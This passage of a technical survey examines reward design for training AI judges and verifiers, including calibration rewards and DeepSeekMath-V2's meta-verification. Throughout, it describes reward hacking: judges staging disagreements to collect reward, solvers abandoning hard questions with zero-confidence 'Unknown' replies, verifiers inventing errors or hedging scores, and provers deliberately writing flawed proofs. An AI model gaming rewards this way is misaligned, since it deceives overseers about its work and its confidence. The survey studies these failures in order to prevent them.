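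The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict. A wrong verdict gets 0.7 if most speakers were right just before the end, 0.5 if most were right at the start, 0.3 if at least one was right at the start, and 0 otherwise. If a speaker has changed position, the discussion reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the speakers agree from the start and discuss nothing, it is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

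Under these two rewards, an unsure judge scores best by staging a disagreement in which speakers take different sides and one then changes position. It can still earn the full reward if its verdict is correct, and it earns some reward even if the verdict is wrong. If the speakers unanimously agree on a wrong verdict, it earns nothing. Only the efficiency reward discourages this strategy, by penalising discussions that turn a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

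Qian and colleagues also adjust the weights during training. Each reward has a target, and its weight rises while the average is below the target and falls slowly once it is above. Format reached its ceiling after about 50 steps, so its weight could shrink while the harder rewards kept theirs. Their ablation crosses the two ideas:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating discussions only | 89.53 | 83.77 |
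| Rewards added first, fixed weights | 87.45 | 83.98 |
| Rewards added first, adaptive weights | 89.98 | 85.64 |
| Normalised separately, fixed weights | 89.74 | 84.98 |
| Normalised separately, adaptive weights | 91.33 | 87.54 |

Separate normalisation raised scores by 1.0 to 2.3 points, and adaptive weights raised them by 1.6 to 2.6. The usual method, a fixed sum of rewards under GRPO, lowered the judge's RewardBench score by two points from its level before reinforcement learning.

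Removing any one of the discussion, efficiency and format rewards lowered scores by two to three points on both benchmarks. Qian and colleagues take this as proof that each is essential. But on RewardBench all three reduced versions scored below the judge that had no reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training is sensitive to any change in the mix of rewards. The ablation did not include a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts, so it shows that the four rewards work better together than three of them do, but leaves open whether the judge needed the other three at all.

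### AdaGuard: paying for reasoning that changes the verdict

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small judges at Capital One to check a user's message against a list of policies and give a verdict on each. Reasoning about every policy is slow, so the judge also selects which policies need it. Training rewards the judge separately for format, for correct verdicts, and for reasoning only about policies it has marked as difficult. Because these rewards differ in scale and in how often they vary, *ADAGUARD* combines them with GDPO.

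The reward for a correct verdict depends on whether the reasoning was necessary. Whenever the judge reasons about a policy, the training system samples a second verdict from it without reasoning and compares the two:

| With reasoning | Without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, difficult policy | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, easy policy | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
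| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A larger model then grades the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the grade sets a multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5 for positive rewards. Kazemi Rad and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1 when the verdict was already right without reasoning. Otherwise, well-written but needless reasoning about an easy policy would earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 for correctly skipping the reasoning. A second limit keeps well-written reasoning from reducing the penalty for a wrong verdict.

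In AdaGuard's ablation, the comparison with the unreasoned verdict controlled how much the judge reasoned but did not make it more accurate. Without that comparison, the judge was reasoning about nearly every policy by step 60 and scored about 80 on F1. With it, but without the quality grades, the judge reasoned about 25% of policies and scored 78.1. With both, it reasoned about 37% and scored 80.0. Together, the two terms therefore reduced computation without reducing accuracy, as intended. The ablation does not vary the normalisation, so it provides no evidence for or against GDPO.

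### Tested terms and habitual ones

Format rewards are the clearest example of a reward included out of habit. JudgeLRM, J4R and RL-TANGO all include one, worth between a fifth and a half of the highest possible reward, and none of them reports what happens without it. J1 compared training with and without a format reward and found no benefit. This is to be expected, because a verdict that a program cannot read earns nothing anyway, and once every judgment in a group follows the format, the format reward has no effect. JudgeLRM's trouble on JudgeBench also showed that a format reward in training does not guarantee well-formatted output later. JudgePanel is the exception, because its other rewards depend on a program finding each speaker's position in the text.

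Rewarding order consistency has the best support. J1 and J4R each changed only how they handled order and found clear gains in position-consistent accuracy, although J1's judge was no more accurate when tested in a single order. J4R's larger gain has yet to be tested with a control for the size of its advantages.

Rewarding closeness to reference scores probably helps a judge that must recognise ties. No separate evidence supports the margin bonus, which rewards the judge for exaggerating the margin. A developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better could leave out both rewards. GDPO has been tested on a judge in one controlled comparison, with a single result reported for each setting. It matters only to developers who have already decided to combine several rewards.

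## Rewarding a judge for accurate confidence

JudgeLRM's margin bonus rewards a judge for sounding sure. Other rewards are designed to calibrate the judge, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the judgments it makes with 80% confidence should be right.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort judgments into bins, usually ten, by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgments that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgments in each bin. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by about ten percentage points on average. A judge can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. If it is right on 60% of pairs and states 60% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not show which verdicts are likely to be wrong.

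### Why a reward needs calibration

A judge's probability that an answer is correct can serve directly as the reward for training a solver. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, argue that calibration makes such rewards comparable across prompts. Suppose a solver writes two answers to each of two problems. The judge gives 0.9 and 0.1 to the answers on the first problem, and 0.55 and 0.45 to those on the second. After subtracting the group mean, the advantages are ±0.4 and ±0.05, so the first problem affects the solver's training eight times as much. This is sensible if the judge's greater confidence is justified, but if the judge is overconfident about problems like the first, they get too much influence.

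Plain GRPO removes the difference because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs of advantages into ±1. Calibration therefore matters more in versions of GRPO that skip this division, or when a developer applies one threshold to all prompts, for example by keeping only answers the judge rates above 0.8.

### Rewards that draw out true probabilities

Let c be the confidence a judge states in its verdict, and let y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two rewards for accurate confidence look equally reasonable:

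Brier (squared-error) reward = 1 − (c − y)²

absolute-error reward = 1 − |c − y|

Both pay 1 for full confidence in a right verdict and 0 for full confidence in a wrong one. Now take a judge that is right with probability 0.7. If it states 0.7, its Brier reward averages 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79, and its absolute-error reward averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Other statements give:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier reward | Average absolute-error reward |
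|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For a judge that is right with probability p, the averages are:

Brier: 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

absolute error: 1 − p + (2p − 1)c

The first is highest when c equals p. The second is a straight line in c, so whenever the judge is more likely right than wrong, its reward is highest if it claims certainty. DeepSeekMath-V2, a judge of mathematical proofs covered in the next section, uses the absolute-error form for its score reward.

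A scoring rule is proper if its average reward is highest when the judge states the true probability, and strictly proper if every other stated probability gets a lower average reward. The Brier and logarithmic rewards are strictly proper, but the absolute-error reward is not proper. The logarithmic reward is ln c for a right verdict and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Its penalty for a wrong verdict is about 4.6 at 99% confidence and grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

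An outcome-only reward has the same flaw as the absolute-error reward if a developer measures a judge's confidence by how often it picks each verdict. When one verdict is right with probability 0.7 and the judge picks it a fraction q of the time, its average reward is 0.3 + 0.4q, the same as under the absolute-error reward, so training pushes q to 1. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose from a list of options, corrects this by subtracting from the reward the probability the model gave to the option it picked, which makes the updates follow the Brier score.

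### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

The Brier reward relies on differences in the size of its penalties, and GRPO can erase those differences. Suppose a judge states a confidence c of around 0.7 that answer B is better, and every judgment in the group is scored against the same label. If the label agrees, a small increase in c raises the reward at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the label disagrees, the same increase lowers the reward at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. When labels for such pairs agree 70% of the time, the two effects cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4.

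Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives both kinds of group roughly the same influence. The upward pressure is then 0.7 and the downward pressure 0.3, so confidence keeps rising, just as it does under absolute error. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the division for this kind of reason in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They cited a 2025 study by Bereket and Leskovec that found GRPO made models overconfident about uncertain outcomes.

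### Judges that report the probability of a preference

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the Brier reward to train judges with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The judge compares two answers, A and B, and states the probability that B is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each of the 50,000 training requests once and each of the 1,000 test requests ten times, playing a different random persona each time to imitate disagreement between people.

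| Judge | Agreement with the majority | ECE | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained, with reasoning | 78.9% | 0.087 | 80.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 89.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained, with reasoning | 72.4% | 0.169 | 64.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 85.8% | 0.102 | 90.1% |

Accuracy rose for both judges, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell only for Qwen. Rescaling the untrained Gemma judge's probabilities gave a slightly lower ECE (0.083) than training did, although Li and colleagues state that their training beat the baselines on every measure. If they kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, that might explain why calibration improved less than accuracy. The logarithmic reward did worse than the Brier reward on both models.

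The gain in accuracy may have little to do with confidence. The trained judges, unlike the untrained ones, learned from 50,000 labels by the same model that labelled the test set. The comparison doesn't include a judge rewarded only for its verdict on those labels, which would show how much the Brier reward contributes. The trained judges scored 44.9% and 46.6% on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration did no harm on objective questions, but they give no JudgeBench scores for the same models before training.

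*SanSi* trained both versions of the model on the same task, one with reinforcement learning and the other with a supervised loss. Accuracy was about the same over three runs with different random seeds, at 71.6%, 71.7% and 71.7% with reinforcement learning and 71.3%, 72.6% and 72.0% with the supervised loss. The version trained with reinforcement learning was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE lower by 0.006 to 0.029 in all three runs.

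### When the model also chooses the answer

Li and colleagues' judge answers a fixed question, so it can adjust only its stated confidence. A solver that writes an answer and then states its confidence can also adjust the answer, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the solver has a 70% chance of solving a problem, trying to solve it and stating 70% confidence earns an average Brier reward of 0.79. Writing nonsense and stating zero confidence earns 1, because the solver predicts its own failure perfectly.

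Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being correct:

reward = y − (c − y)²

A solver that honestly reports its chance of success, p, now earns p² on average, which rises with p, while giving up earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. The proof covers any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, if the correctness reward is large enough.

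The size of the correctness reward matters. This table gives the average reward for honest work at three chances of success. Giving up earns 0 at every size.

| Chance of success | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

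Doubling the weight on the Brier term means a solver gets more reward by giving up whenever its chance of success is below one half. With the logarithmic term, that threshold is about 0.65. A solver trained on either reward would do best by answering the easy questions and abandoning the hard ones.

Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for such rewards. The reward must be a proper scoring rule that rises with confidence for right answers and falls with confidence for wrong ones. At zero confidence, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. Correctness plus Brier meets this condition because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. The version with the doubled Brier term fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one earns 0.

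### Giving up on the hard questions

Tan and colleagues then looked for this behaviour in practice. They trained three small models, of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Two datasets were mathematical. Two came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, and in one of these the team had removed two of the texts at random, which left some questions without the facts they needed. On that version, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached these accuracies:

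| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Late in training it wrote replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. A second model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, declined to answer 53% of the hard questions under this reward, but only 6% when rewarded only for correctness.

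Calibration scores alone would not have revealed the problem. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the BigMath dataset with only the logarithmic reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005, far better than any useful model in the study, but its accuracy was 0.01%.

The models did not always learn to exploit the loophole. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term hardly changed accuracy, even on the hard problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time and would have received more reward by giving up. On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set, the same reward drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differed.

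The correctness-plus-Brier reward, which passes their test, mostly preserved accuracy. On BigMath, accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 67.4% for the correctness-only reward, and ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.317. Damani and colleagues had found similar results with a 7-billion-parameter model on their own version of HotpotQA, where accuracy was 62.1% against 63.0% and ECE was 0.03 against 0.37. On six other datasets, their calibrated model was slightly more accurate, at 56.2% against 53.9%.

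A safe reward can still weaken the incentive to attempt hard questions. On a question with a one-in-five chance of success, an honest attempt receives 0.2 on average under correctness only, but 0.04 with the Brier term added. This may explain why Qwen 3, trained on correctness plus Brier, declined 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions and was right on 18.9% of them, compared with 21.3% for correctness only. Another reward that passes the test gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the same attempt receives only 0.02 on average. On the easy DeepMath problems, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness only.

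A few runs failed when the model's confidence settled at about 10 for hundreds of updates, even though its written analysis often expressed certainty. The model was probably using a scale from 0 to 10 by mistake. Tan and colleagues reran these and evaluated the new runs. None of the rewards depends on whether the stated confidence matches the analysis written above it.

These models were solvers, and a judge with only two verdicts has less room for this kind of hacking. One of its verdicts always has at least an even chance of being correct, so giving up never brings a higher expected reward, even with the doubled Brier term. Under the Brier reward alone, however, "right" at 0.7 and "wrong" at 0.3 get the same reward, so the judge has no incentive to name the likelier verdict. A judge that must find the first error among many steps is closer to a solver, because its best guess may have well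 below an even chance of being correct. Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking for the probability of a fixed claim.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

A developer can also calibrate a judge after training, without any reward for confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor start from a decision model of about 26 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.8-27B. The model reads a problem, a solution and a question such as "Is the final answer correct?", and an added output layer gives a probability for each option without the model writing a rationale. That layer was trained on general decision tasks, not on reward-model data.

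The judge answers each question with the options in both orders, and the system averages the results to reduce position bias. It then adjusts the averaged probability p:

reward = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 on 1,024 labelled answers that other models wrote to MATH problems. A raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85, and 0.5 becomes 0.36.

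This adjustment cannot change which of two answers the judge rates higher, but it raises the cutoff for counting an answer as right from a raw probability of 0.50 to 0.63. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that temperature scaling, a simpler adjustment that divides a model's raw scores by one number, leaves every predicted option unchanged.

To test the added layer, Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the decision model with its starting model, reading the latter's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. They also included a scalar reward model of 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million preference pairs. Each judge received 100 labels for calibration:

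| Benchmark | Decision model: accuracy, ECE | Starting model: accuracy, ECE | Scalar reward model: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, one answer at a time | 73.5%, 0.058 | 65.8%, 0.059 | 66.8%, 0.073 |
| JudgeBench | 78.0%, 0.066 | 70.8%, 0.067 | 74.4%, 0.063 |
| RM-Bench | 89.1%, 0.030 | 84.8%, 0.036 | 95.1%, 0.022 |
| RewardBench 2 | 85.2%, 0.041 | 84.7%, 0.033 | 89.4%, 0.030 |

With equal labels, the three judges are about equally well calibrated. The decision model is more accurate on the first two benchmarks, and this advantage comes from the decision training, since all three judges received the same kind of calibration.

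The decision model's calibration carried over to new material better than the starting model's. The adjustment fitted on mathematics lowered the decision model's ECE on four other kinds of task but raised the starting model's on all four. The decision model was still overconfident on code, where it was right only 74% of the time when its raw confidence was above 0.9.

### Training a solver on the judge's probabilities

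Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained a solver of 1.7 billion parameters on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 updates, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Only the reward differed between runs:

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Starting model's probability | 75.5% |
| Decision model's probability | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

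Rewards from the decision model worked as well for training the solver as rewards from the answer key, even though the decision model saw no reference answers. The run with random rewards rules out the possibility that training on any reward would have helped. On the solver's own answers, the decision model's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the starting model. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the solver's true accuracy throughout the 100 updates, so the solver showed no sign of learning to exploit it in that time.

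It is much less clear whether better calibration produced a better solver. The 1.3-point lead over the starting model's reward could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). Any real gain could also come from the decision model being better at ranking answers. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it rated that answer highest 59% of the time, against 52% for the starting model. The experiment did not include a run with the decision model's unadjusted probabilities, which would have isolated the effect of calibration.

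The judge was overconfident on hard problems, although it was slightly underconfident on the full set. On 1,758 problems that the solver got right in at most three of eight attempts, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. One fixed adjustment cannot correct both errors. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* notes the same limit for temperature scaling when two sources of data share a temperature.

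During training on these hard problems, wrong answers also received up to half credit for the steps before their first error. The solver reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, a difference that could be chance. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this narrow gap to overconfidence, but the partial credit also narrows it. They propose refitting the adjustment on about 100 labelled hard answers. The same remedy reduced ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

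These training results come from one run per reward, on one small solver and only in mathematics. The judge is about 15 times the size of the solver, so some of the gains may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a solver on the scalar reward model or on a judge that writes rationales, so the experiment does not show how a calibrated probability compares with either as a reward.

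## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the errors that a verifier reports

A judge can state its confidence accurately and still give false reasons for its verdicts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier of mathematical proofs with a reward that depends partly on whether its reasons are true. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the verifier in November 2025.

Many proof problems have no final answer that developers could compare with an answer key or use to compute rollout labels. The verifier therefore has to assess the argument itself, and it does so without a reference solution.

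The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 writes an analysis that lists the problems it found in a proof, then scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. The training data came from 17,503 contest problems. A model wrote and refined proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs.

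The original reward was:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. The format term is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a readable score, and 0 otherwise. Because this term multiplies the rest of the reward, a correctly formatted response with a completely wrong score gets a reward of 0.

### Invented errors

Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd number n, and a model writes:

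1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive numbers.
2. Both n − 1 and n + 1 are even, and one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 12.
3. Since 24 is a multiple of 12, the product is divisible by 24.

The claim is true, but step 3 does not follow, because 36 is divisible by 12 but not by 24. A sound proof would add that one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4. If an expert scores this proof 0, a verifier that also scores it 0 earns the full reward, even if the only error it reports does not exist.

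To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the analyses of their initial verifier. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It gives an analysis 0 if every error it reports is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gives 0.5 if the reported errors are real but the score does not fit them or the wording is inaccurate. Any other analysis gets 1. This grade multiplies the reward:

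reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade

If the meta-verifier applies its rubric correctly, four analyses of the flawed proof earn:

| Errors reported | Score | Original reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 does not follow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 does not follow, and the factorisation in step 1 is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The factorisation in step 1 is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
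| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the original reward, GRPO would give the first three analyses the same advantage, +0.58. With the new reward, the four advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so GRPO discourages rejecting the proof for an invented reason as strongly as accepting the proof.

The last row shows that the rubric gives a grade of 1 to an analysis that reports no errors, even when the proof contains an obvious one, because the meta-verifier checks only the errors that the verifier reports. Missed errors lower the verifier's reward only through the score it gives the proof.

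This makes the verifier's best strategy more lenient when it cannot locate a suspected error. Suppose the verifier assigns probability p to the expert's score being 0 and 1 − p to its being 1. Accepting the proof has an expected reward of 1 − p. Scoring it 0 without naming an error has an expected reward of p ÷ 2, because the rubric allows only half marks for a score that the analysis does not support. Accepting is therefore better when p is below two thirds. Under the original reward, the threshold was one half.

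### A bias towards the middle score

The distance term has a flaw of its own. It is the absolute-error reward from the previous section, which is not a proper scoring rule, and on a three-point scale it can favour the middle score. Suppose the verifier thinks that the expert's score is 0 with probability 0.4, 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.4:

- Reporting 0.5 earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average.
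- Reporting 1 earns 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, and so does reporting 0.

The least likely score earns the highest reward. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would remove the incentive to choose that score, but would also give a near miss the same reward as a complete miss.

The meta-verifier discourages this kind of hedging. If the verifier has found no error, a score of 0.5 does not fit its analysis, so the meta-verifier gives a grade of 0.5 and the average reward falls to 0.3, below the 0.5 that reporting 1 still earns. Hedging remains advantageous only when the verifier can point to a real defect that might count as minor.

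### What the quality score measures

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this quality, and its grades had also been part of the training reward. The rise shows that training increased the grades it rewarded, but some of it could come from analyses that get higher grades without being more truthful.

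The verifier could also have raised its average grade by reporting fewer errors, since an analysis that reports none and gives a score of 1 always gets full marks. The steady accuracy of the scores makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a verifier that missed more errors in flawed proofs could stay as accurate by reporting fewer nonexistent errors in sound ones.

The independent evidence concerns the whole system. Mathematicians graded proofs written by a model trained with the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek later reused the techniques in a general-purpose model, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 international and Chinese olympiads.

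These results would be unlikely with a poor verifier, but they do not isolate the effect of meta-verification. Shao and colleagues would have needed to train a second prover with a verifier trained on only the original reward. An easier test would be to have experts grade analyses the verifier wrote before and after meta-verification was added to its reward, without telling them which were which.

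### Labels from repeated verification

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and experts needed more time to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports an error goes through m rounds of meta-verification, and it counts as valid if a majority of the rounds confirm its findings.
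3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis has a confirmed error, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

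Meta-verification prevents false alarms from piling up as the number of analyses grows. Suppose one analysis finds the error in a flawed proof 20% of the time and invents an error in a sound proof 5% of the time. Suppose also that meta-verification confirms 90% of real errors and 10% of invented ones, and that one valid analysis is enough:

| | 1 analysis | 16 analyses | 16 analyses with meta-verification |
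|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof rejected | 20% | 97% | 96% |
| Sound proof rejected | 5% | 56% | 8% |

Without meta-verification, extra analyses trade one kind of false label for the other, as extra rollouts do.

The arithmetic holds only if mistakes in the analyses are independent. If the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of error, all 16 analyses will miss it. A proof with that error then gets a label of 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to accept such proofs.

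Agreement between different models does not remove this risk either. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a label only if all five judgments from three models agreed. They divided their proofs into 30 groups by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote the proof, and had people check a sample from each group. Only 18 groups passed. In those, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels, so even a unanimous label may need a human spot check.

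Yang and colleagues also found that when only the verdict earned a reward, their verifier sometimes wrote repetitive or garbled analyses that happened to end in the right verdict. The reward reinforced these analyses. In the runs that collapsed, the verifier's output often degenerated within 5 to 10 updates of the first signs. They added a model that checks for such writing and withholds the reward when it finds any. This check is much weaker than meta-verification, because a fluent analysis of an invented error would pass.

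### Finding an error and checking one

Automatic labelling depends on meta-verification being easier than verification. This is plausible, because a verifier has to search the whole proof while a meta-verifier is told where to look. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested the idea with one model, gpt-oss-120b, on proofs for research-level problems. When the model assessed whole proofs, it gave a flawed proof a higher rejection score than a sound one 68% of the time. When it assessed proposed errors one at a time, it ranked an error that invalidated the proof above one that did not 90% of the time.

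The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss. But the advantage persisted when Nie and colleagues combined the two tasks in a system called OSVerify. One component divides the proof into parts and proposes errors in each part and in the whole. Another checks every proposed error against the full proof, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the proof. They compared OSVerify with 16 votes on the whole proof, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the sound proofs. Voting rejected 35.9% of the flawed research-level proofs, and OSVerify rejected 58.0%.

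OSVerify rejected more flawed proofs at every computing budget tested, and the benefit of more votes levelled off, so extra computation does not explain the gap. Training the checking component by reinforcement learning raised the rejection rate from 58.0% to 62.3% on one benchmark and from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam problems, but lowered it slightly on a third benchmark, from 84.7% to 83.2%.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results held after corrections. OSVerify was also the verifier in an automated system that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a research programme in number theory.

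### Training the prover

Shao and colleagues used the verifier's score as the reward for the prover. When they asked the prover to check its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

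The verifier scores the proof. The self-assessment score uses the same reward as the verifier's training, so it depends on how close the score the prover gives its proof is to the verifier's and on whether the errors the prover reports are real.

A correct proof that the prover recognises as correct earns a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the prover identifies the flaw and 0 if it claims success. A proof with a minor gap earns 0.62 if the prover admits the gap and 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. The prover therefore gains most by finding its errors and fixing them before it finishes.

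Like the confidence rewards for solvers, this reward can favour giving up. A prover that has a 15% chance of success and cannot tell whether it has succeeded earns 0.15 on average if it always claims success. It earns 0.24 if it instead writes a deliberately flawed proof and describes the flaw. If the prover can check its work reliably, trying is always better, because it earns 1 for each success and 0.24 for each failure. Shao and colleagues report no deliberate failures. They started each prover from a trained verifier, which may have helped prevent them.

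For each contest problem, the prover began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in all. It then revised the best proofs in response to some of the analyses, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64. On the other problems, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

### AdvancedMathBench: comparing the analysis with an expert's

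*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verifiers reach the right verdict without an adequate explanation. Its test set has 888 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs, with errors marked by experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when a meta-verifier also graded its analysis. The 11 models tested dropped by an average of 12.3 points, although some of the drop reflects incomplete analyses rather than false ones.

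Kong and colleagues then used the same meta-verifier as a source of reward in training their own verifier, which has 35 billion parameters. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with the expert's notes:

| Analysis | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, with every relevant error found and no significant false ones | 1 |
| Right verdict and the main error found, with lesser errors missed or a few false ones added | 0.75 |
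| Right verdict, but the main error missed or many false ones reported | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

This reward accounts for missed errors, which the DeepSeek rubric does not, but it penalises invented ones less. A verifier that rejected the proof about n³ − n only because of the factorisation would still earn 0.5. The comparison is also an easier task, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The drawback is that experts have to annotate the proofs used for training, about 2,000 in this case, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can grade analyses of proofs that no expert has seen.

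The ablation used 94 held-out proofs. Balanced F1 combines the first two columns, as F1 does on ProcessBench, and the last three rows each add a change to the row above:

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with the meta-verifier's reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
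| Plus more annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Plus flawed proofs repaired and labelled sound | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Plus acceptance only if all eight passes accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

This is the direct comparison that *DeepSeekMath-V2* lacks, and it favours the meta-verifier's reward by 2.6 points. The evidence is thin, because the 4.8-point gain on flawed proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs. All the scores in the table also depend only on the verdict, so they do not show whether the analyses became more truthful. Correcting the balance of sound and flawed proofs made a much larger difference (12.7 points), as balancing the labels did for StepWiser.

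The last row shows that repeated checks by one model are far from independent. If each pass independently accepted a sound proof with a probability of 81.4%, all eight would accept only 19% of sound proofs. The actual figure was 79.4%, so the passes nearly always agreed about a given sound proof. They also agreed about most of the flawed proofs they missed, since all eight still accepted 15% of flawed proofs. A labelling procedure that relies on repeated analyses will have the same problem if its verifier is this consistent.

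### OmniVerifier-M1: marking the error instead of describing it

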